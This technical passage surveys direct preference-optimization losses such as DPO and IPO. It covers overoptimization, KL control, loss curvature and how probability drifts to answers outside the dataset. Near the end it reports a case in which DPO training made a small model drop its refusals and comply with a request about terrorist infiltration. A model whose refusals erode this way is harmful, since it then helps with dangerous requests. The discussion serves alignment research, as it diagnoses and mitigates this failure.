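Tang and colleagues made this comparison for the six losses in their *Generalized Preference Optimization* paper, adapting the artificial setting of Gao and colleagues to summarization. A preference model with 11 billion parameters served as the ground truth. It relabeled the training pairs and later compared each trained policy's summaries with those of a policy trained directly on the preference model's judgments. For each loss, the researchers trained much smaller T5 policies for 20,000 steps over a wide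 range of β and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

Across all the checkpoints, the six losses gave similar curves of win rate against KL divergence. Each curve rose and then fell, with a peak of about the same height at about the same KL divergence. The losses differed mainly in the β that brought a policy to that peak. At large β, KL divergence was lowest with the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher with the hinge loss, and highest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. At small β, the losses hardly differed.

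Another test used the original human labels, with a prompted PaLM 2 model judging 2,000 summaries. Every loss did best with β between about 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, the losses mostly performed about equally. So in this test β mattered more than the choice of loss, and the best β no longer differed tenfold between losses.

These results suggest that IPO may have succeeded with the largest Pythia model only because its runs stopped short of the KL divergence at which quality starts to fall. If so, DPO with a larger β would have avoided overoptimization just as well.

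A finite target can still allow the policy to move this much because the target applies to margins on pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence depends on the answers that the policy generates. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of the average of ½h², provided the pairs come from the current policy and training treats that sample as fixed. An offline loss controls the same quantity, but on answers that did not come from the current policy.

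Near the reference policy, the difference is small. In runs with the squared loss, the average of ½h² on the dataset rose from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30. With a small β, the policy moved beyond this range and the relationship weakened. The squared loss still controlled margins on the dataset, but this no longer reliably controlled the KL divergence.

### IPO's decline on other datasets

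Many of the same researchers tested IPO more thoroughly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which used IPO to compare training on fresh answers with training on a fixed dataset. The offline version learned from existing pairs, while the online version learned from new pairs generated by the current policy and labeled by a preference model trained on the same original data.

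The study covered four datasets: summarization, helpful conversations, harmless conversations, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Again, an 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels and judged the results. The policies had 770 million parameters. For the offline version, the researchers varied the learning rate, the length of training, and β, which they set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. In the usual form of the IPO loss, those values give target margins of 5, 1 and 0.5. (The paper prints the target as β/2, but it also describes a larger β as stronger regularization, which fits the usual 1/(2β).)

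Offline IPO overoptimized on all four datasets. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. A 3-billion-parameter policy reached a higher peak but also declined. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that IPO's finite target is enough to prevent overoptimization. It also makes the result for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model look less general, though it does not directly contradict that result because the model families, labels and training lengths were different.

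Online IPO declined too, but from a higher peak, and it generally produced better answers than offline IPO at the same KL divergence. The comparison favored offline training because it pooled offline results from many settings, while the online runs used a single setting with little tuning. Changing the source of the answers while keeping the loss fixed made a clear difference, whereas changing the loss on fixed data had made very little difference in the six-loss comparison.

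Ranking accuracy was again a poor guide to answer quality. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though they ranked only around 50% or fewer of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60 to 70% for the offline policies.

### Longer training and the curvature of the loss

The best evidence for a practical advantage comes from longer training. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the Reddit summaries for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or roughly seven epochs. They compared DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss, choosing β for each from 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model.

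Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first and reached their best results after about 2,000 steps, less than one epoch. DPO then collapsed, while IPO stayed close to its peak for the rest of the run. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell sharply under DPO but only mildly under IPO. Versions of the two losses without a reference policy followed the same pattern, although removing the reference policy made IPO's summaries slightly but consistently worse.

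This result is compatible with the similar curves at equal KL divergence. Two losses can move a policy along the same curve, but IPO may slow down near the peak while DPO continues past it into the decline. If so, DPO stopped at the right time would do nearly as well as IPO, but stopping late would do less harm with IPO.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, or how sharply a loss bends. If a loss bends sharply around its minimum, a policy with nearly minimal loss must also have nearly the best margins, whereas an almost flat loss is nearly the same for very different margins. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss falls only from about 0.0007 at h = 73 to 0.0002 at h = 83, while the odds of the preferred answer grow by another factor of 22,000. The squared loss in this experiment, (βh − 1)² with β = 0.5, rises from zero at its target of h = 2 to 25 at h = 12.

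Their theorem turns this into a limit on how far a trained policy π can be from π*, the policy with the best margin on every pair:

E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ √(Δ/c) + √(CΔ/c) + (e^H/2) · CΔ/c

Δ is how much the average loss of π exceeds that of π*, and c is the curvature. C is smaller when the dataset covers the answers of π* well, and H is a limit on the size of the margins. For the squared loss, c is constant. For the logistic loss, it shrinks exponentially as the margins grow, so the guarantee gets weaker exactly when the policy is moving far away. At the end of training, the researchers measured these values:

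| Loss | β | Average size of margin h | Curvature with respect to βh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2 |

The curvatures with respect to h are β² times these values, about 0.0000066 and 0.5, so the gap is even larger. IPO's average margin was also above its target of 2.

The curvature account also fits SLiC's behavior in the Pythia experiments, since the hinge loss has no curvature on either side of its corner.

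The theorem doesn't fully explain the better summaries, though. Each loss has its own π*, and the theorem implies that training with the squared loss should end up near that loss's π*, but not that this policy writes better summaries than the logistic loss's π*. The theorem also assumes that a single policy can have the best margin on every pair. For the squared loss, this requires preference probabilities to rise linearly with the difference in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

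The limit is also too loose to be useful numerically. The proof assumes that the absolute value of every answer's log-probability is at most H/4. A summary with a log-probability of −40 therefore requires H to be at least 160, and e^160 is about 10⁶⁹. At that size, the last term is useless for either loss unless Δ is almost exactly zero.

Some of IPO's advantage in the experiment could still come from stronger regularization. Near the reference policy, the squared loss at β = 0.5 regularizes about as strongly as the logistic loss at β = 1, which is ten times the value chosen for DPO. The search included β = 1 for DPO, but β = 0.1 gave better results. The published DPO training curves cover only β = 0.1, so they don't show whether β = 1 would have prevented the collapse. Agarwal and colleagues also did not compare the losses at equal KL divergence.

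The learning rate of 0.0001 may also have contributed. It was three to ten times the rates in Tang and colleagues' six-loss comparison, which also trained T5 models on this task with the same optimizer. The judge's instructions, which called for very short summaries, may also make the collapse look worse. If DPO made the summaries longer, as it often does, this judge would have penalized the added length.

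### Newer models with separate tuning

By 2025, researchers were comparing these losses on stronger models and tuning each loss separately. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B on general instructions, and also tested the smaller Llama model on the Reddit summaries. For the Llama models, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates with every loss. They then checked the best settings on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

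After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The comparison included three ways of bounding an offline loss:

| Method | What the loss does | Form of bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPO | Sets one target for the margin | Bounded target |
| Cal-DPO | Adds a separate target for each answer's log-ratio, 1/(2β) for the preferred answer and −1/(2β) for the rejected one | Bounded target for each answer |
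| APO-Zero | Applies a sigmoid to each answer's implicit reward | Bounded loss |

Unlike IPO, Cal-DPO penalizes a drop in the preferred answer's probability, but it did not outperform tuned DPO. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, quality depended most on whether a loss compares the two answers directly, as DPO and IPO do, or scores each one separately, as Cal-DPO and APO-Zero do. They found that even this distinction mattered mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

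The result confirms on larger and newer models that a bounded target does not raise the best achievable quality. It is weaker evidence on whether a bounded target prevents overoptimization, because a search over 24 or more settings will usually find a good one even for a loss that fails badly in most of them. If IPO's advantage is that it works in more settings, comparing only the best setting for each loss will not show it.

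Comparisons of IPO can also go wrong in a more basic way, depending on how the software calculates an answer's log-probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, divide log-probabilities by answer length for some losses but not for DPO. For IPO, the choice between summing over tokens and averaging over them completely changes the target. With two 200-token answers and β = 0.1, it has these effects:

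| | Summed over tokens | Averaged over tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target for the calculated margin | 5 | 5 |
| Target for the whole-answer margin h | 5 | 1,000 |
| Average shift needed per token in each answer | 0.0125 | 2.5 |

A shift of 2.5 multiplies a token's probability by about 12, which is impossible for a token whose probability is already above 8%. With averaging, the target is far out of reach, and IPO at β = 0.1 keeps pushing the margin upward much as DPO does. Restoring a whole-answer target of 5 would require β = 20. Averaging also makes the target for h grow with the length of the answers, so the target no longer limits every pair equally. An IPO result at a given β is hard to interpret unless we know which version the experiment used.

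Adjusting β during training is another way to control how far DPO moves the policy from the reference policy. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) choose a separate β for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the odds of the preferred answer would change if the model had trained with a slightly lower or higher β. This estimate takes little computation because it combines the outputs of the current policy and the reference policy. If a lower β would make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, the method lowers β. If a higher β would do so, it raises β, and otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next update.

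Lee and colleagues tested ε-DPO against alternatives including IPO and SLiC-HF on instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 models, and it outperformed most of them. ε-DPO keeps the logistic loss, so a pair with unanimous labels still has an infinite target, whatever β it uses.

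## Responses outside the dataset

Every bounded pairwise target fixes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers but does not constrain their sum. Both probabilities can therefore fall together without increasing the loss, and the lost probability goes to other answers.

Suppose a prompt has one labeled pair. The reference policy gives each of the two answers a probability of 30%, and all other answers together 40%. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is h = 5. Many policies reach it, including these two:

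| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer | 30% | 59.6% | 0.0596% |
| Rejected answer | 30% | 0.40% | 0.0004% |
| All other answers | 40% | 40% | 99.94% |
| Margin h | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| IPO loss | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Policy B makes both compared answers a thousand times less likely than policy A does, and almost always writes an answer that nobody compared. Its IPO loss is still the lowest possible, the same as A's, and both policies have a DPO loss of 0.474.

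The loss does not restrict which other answers gain probability. If a single answer with a reference probability of one in a million received all of the 99.94%, the KL divergence would be 13.8, compared with 0.39 for policy A. The objective behind IPO would rule this policy out, because its KL penalty of 1.38 is more than the highest possible win rate, but a loss that covers only one pair does not rule it out.

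### What the minimum leaves open

A policy over m possible answers has m − 1 free probabilities. Comparisons that link k of those answers fix k − 1 ratios between their probabilities, which leaves m − k probabilities undetermined. With 200-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000, m is about 10⁹⁴⁰, while k is usually 2.

Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique global minimum requires data on every answer that the reference policy can produce. Their appendix shows that with three possible answers and data on only the first two, every policy with the right ratio between those two is a global minimum, however much probability it gives the third.

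Rafailov and colleagues give a similar example for DPO. Their dataset has two opposite labels on the same pair, so the best margin is zero. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both minimize the loss, if the second is treated as the limit of policies that keep the first two answers equally likely. The example depends on the conflicting labels, because with a single label DPO's best margin would be infinite. IPO's best margin is always finite, so its loss has infinitely many minimizers even with one label, as long as the prompt has other possible answers.

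DPO's optima are worse when labels do not conflict. Fisch and colleagues analyze a dataset whose pairs share no answers, using a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. In this setting, a policy minimizes the DPO loss if the probability of every rejected answer goes to zero and every preferred answer keeps a nonzero probability, however small. The optima therefore include policies that almost never produce the preferred answers. In the example above, a policy with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ for the preferred answer and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the rejected one has a DPO loss of 0.00004 at β = 0.1.

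A finite target removes part of this problem. Under IPO with β = 0.1, the odds of the rejected answer against the preferred one fall by a factor of 148 and then stop, whereas under DPO they go to zero. But IPO constrains the total probability of the two answers no more than DPO does, so that total can still fall very low, as it does under policy B.

### Which answers gain

When a loss has more than one minimum, which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimizer, and how parameter updates for one answer affect the others.

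Fisch and colleagues illustrate the last point with a simple model that draws each token independently. They prove that DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability, and that probability shifts toward strings that repeat whichever token most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c, d and e, the preferred answer is "a b c d", the rejected one is "a b c e", and all 625 four-token strings start out equally likely. The only way to widen the margin is to make d more likely and e less likely. IPO changes the same two parameters in the same direction as DPO but stops at its target:

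| | "a b c d" (preferred) | "a b c e" (rejected) | "d d d d" (never compared) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.41% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.022% | 0.00015% | 41% |
| DPO, unlimited training | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The preferred answer's probability rises slightly at first, then falls to 86% below its initial value by the time IPO reaches its target at β = 0.1. The finite target stops the decline, but by then 41% of the probability has gone to a meaningless string. A larger β stops the decline sooner.

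Rafailov and colleagues found the same kind of shift in a small decision tree. An answer was a sequence of choices with three options at each step, and the dataset held a single comparison between two sequences. They trained a recurrent neural network on the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. The compared sequences lost probability and some unseen sequences gained a substantial amount with all three losses, despite IPO's finite target and SLiC's hinge.

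Azar and colleagues reported a better result for IPO. Their policy chose among three answers, a, b and c, each with its own adjustable score, and the dataset contained no comparisons involving c. After 18,000 training steps from a uniform reference policy, DPO had moved far from the reference at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to it when β was large.

The dataset printed in the paper cannot explain this difference. It has one label for a over b and one for b over a, so both losses are at their minimum under the uniform policy, and only noise from small batches could move either loss away from it. Azar and colleagues introduce the test as a case in which one answer never wins, so the actual data may have included a comparison that c lost.

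The design would also have kept c from taking over with any loss. The margin between a and b depends only on their two scores, so training never changes c's score. IPO has infinitely many minima here, but if a had simply beaten b, gradient descent at β = 0.1 would have reached a harmless one. It would have raised a's score by 2.5 and lowered b's by 2.5, reducing c's probability from 33% to 7.5%.

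Even that result can reverse with a different reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer 1%, the rejected answer 60% and all others combined 39%. The same changes in score then raise the preferred answer to 22% and the others to 70%, because lowering the score of a common answer frees more probability than raising the score of a rare one takes up.

So the contrast between the three-answer test and the decision tree probably has little to do with IPO. The tree used a network whose parameters affect many sequences at once, as in a language model, and its starting policy had just learned the preferred sequence. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity to the list of hidden constraints that affect the result. These constraints can keep a model from reaching the degenerate optima. They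 also weaken the theoretical link to RLHF, because the derivations of DPO and IPO assume that training can reach any policy.

### Rewards for the model's own answers

In online RLHF, by contrast, if an answer that nobody compared becomes common, the policy generates it during training, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty applies to it. A cap limits the reward it can earn. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an answer's probability at the optimum is at most exp(1/β), or about 22,000, times its reference probability. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million therefore cannot exceed 2.2%, whereas the IPO loss allowed the same answer to reach 99.94%.

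Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this contrast in *The Importance of Online Data*. As with PAR, a bounded reward limits the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The limit is 2R/β when learned rewards lie between −R and R. They consider bounded rewards a realistic assumption because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO and IPO have no comparable guarantee when the reference policy does not cover some answers, even if they fit the data well.

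Their counterexample for DPO needs only a small error. Suppose training gets the margin between two answers exactly right but sets both implicit rewards 0.1 too low. At β = 0.1, each answer then has e⁻¹, or 37%, of the probability it should have. If those two answers should have had all the probability, the remaining 63% must go to answers outside the data. In the formal version, the reference policy never produces those outside answers, so the KL divergence is infinite. In practice, the divergence would be large but finite, because a language model gives almost every string some probability.

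A cap does not make the reward model accurate on unfamiliar answers, so a bad answer can still score near the maximum. The guarantee on the quality of the RLHF policy assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the reference policy's answers. It also weakens if a policy within the allowed KL divergence can make some answers far more likely than the reference policy does.

The KL penalty protects against unseen answers only if it covers them, and the DPO loss cannot guarantee that it does. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty applies only to answers in the dataset. Under that second objective, if an answer outside the dataset has a reward of r_out, the highest of all, the optimal probability of a compared answer with reward r is

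π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(−1 − (r_out − r)/β)

Every compared answer therefore falls to at most 37% of its reference probability. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.2, it falls to 5%. The lost probability goes to the highest-reward answers outside the dataset, where there is no penalty. Pipano and colleagues argue that when a prompt has only two compared answers, a better one almost certainly exists. DPO does not have to reach this solution, since the ordinary RLHF optimum also fits the loss. IPO has the same ambiguity, because its target also depends only on reward differences between compared answers.

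Song and colleagues tested a direct repair called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on answers that the current policy generates, which need no labels or reward scores. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries for one epoch, with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the results:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
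| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gains are consistent with the idea that DPO's weakness lies in how it handles responses outside the dataset. But the extra penalty also strengthens the overall regularization, and a larger β might have produced part of the same gain. HyPO's win rates were still below published results for PPO, so controlling the KL divergence does not explain all of online training's advantage.

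### When preferred answers become less likely

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred answer's probability during training. It is common and not always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often create the reference policy by training it on the preferred answers. That policy already fits those answers about as well as it can, so nearly any change lowers their average log-probability. In the experiments with Reddit summaries, win rates rose at first as the preferred summaries became less likely, and declined only after the probability of those summaries had fallen further.

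That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred answers even when the reference policy was not trained that way. When the dataset was small relative to the model's capacity, IPO raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones. In other cases, probability shifted to answers outside the dataset, which could be better or worse.

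Song and colleagues reproduced both outcomes in simulations. In the first, 100 possible answers shared 16 features, and the training pairs covered only the first 50, which did not include the best answer. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers and raised that of the best answer, because the shared features let them generalize from the answers in the training pairs. In the second simulation, 500 answers shared no features, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO again moved probability to answers outside the data, but nothing indicated which of those answers were good.

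*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) traces part of the fall to interactions between pairs. It compared one DPO update on a single pair with updates on data from 64 prompts. The single update raised the probability of the preferred answer and others with a similar meaning, lowered that of the rejected answer, and barely affected unrelated answers. With many pairs, an update for one pair also changed the probabilities of similar answers in other pairs, which could make preferred answers less likely. A target for each pair does not remove this interference, because it limits the final margin and not the side effects of reaching it.

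Similar answers within a pair are another risk, as in the example with "a b c d" and "a b c e". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem for these methods. It cites experiments by Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it, a small open model, at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but could comply after DPO training shifted probability away from refusals. Razin and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers from the model's internal representations of each. Removing the most similar pairs could prevent displacement more effectively than adding supervised training on the preferred answers.

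Displacement is therefore a safety problem as well as a quality problem. If both answers in a pair are refusals, a loss that controls only their ratio does nothing to keep the model refusing.

### Controlling the total

Several methods try to control the total as well as the ratio. Bounded-DPO sets a lower bound on the preferred answer's probability, and χPO uses a chi-squared penalty, but both are only partial remedies.

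*C2-DPO* (2025) adds a penalty when the two implicit rewards in a pair do not sum to about zero. If both answers lose probability, both implicit rewards are negative and the penalty grows. The sum is −0.36 for policy A and −1.74 for policy B. Cal-DPO's separate targets for the two answers also sum to zero, but it did not outperform tuned DPO, so controlling the sum does not necessarily produce better answers.

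Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, find the source of the problem by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. One part raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer according to how often it wins. The other penalizes differences in implicit reward between answers, regardless of which one won. The second part needs no labels, so it could cover every possible answer, but DPO calculates it only on the labeled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that if it did cover every answer and an optimum existed, the probabilities of all uncompared answers would change by the same factor. Answers that usually win would change by a larger factor, and those that usually lose by a smaller one. Policy B would then be impossible, since its preferred answer falls to 0.2% of its reference probability while the others rise.

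Covering every answer takes too much computation, so PRO treats all uncompared answers as one. It gives them the probability left over from the labeled answers, as in the first table's row for all other answers. This restores a limit on their total probability but does not control how the model divides it among them, so a single bad answer could still receive most of it. PRO performed as well as DPO or better in the paper's tests.

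Pipano and colleagues change the penalty in their loss, SquaredPO, by replacing the log-ratio log a with (log a)/a, where a is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. This expression peaks at a = e, so the loss does not reward raising a preferred answer's probability beyond 2.72 times its reference value. If the probability falls below that reference value, the gradient that raises it becomes stronger.

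However, the loss can still fall when the probabilities of both answers fall. Suppose the preferred answer is at its reference probability and the rejected one is at half. The quantity that β multiplies is then 1.39. If both probabilities halve, it rises to 4.16, which lowers the loss. Pipano and colleagues nevertheless report less displacement than with DPO after training Llama 3 8B on the Reddit summaries for four epochs, along with competitive results on standard benchmarks.

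The loss can also include answers from the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic methods do this with an extra KL penalty. Hu and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in one of their losses, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* approximates it with the data used to train the reference policy. None of these penalties needs new preference labels. They discourage policy B because it stops giving the two answers that the reference policy gives 60% of the time. They are weaker against a rare bad answer that gains a moderate amount of probability. The reference policy almost never produces that answer, so the penalty reflects only the probability that the common answers lose.
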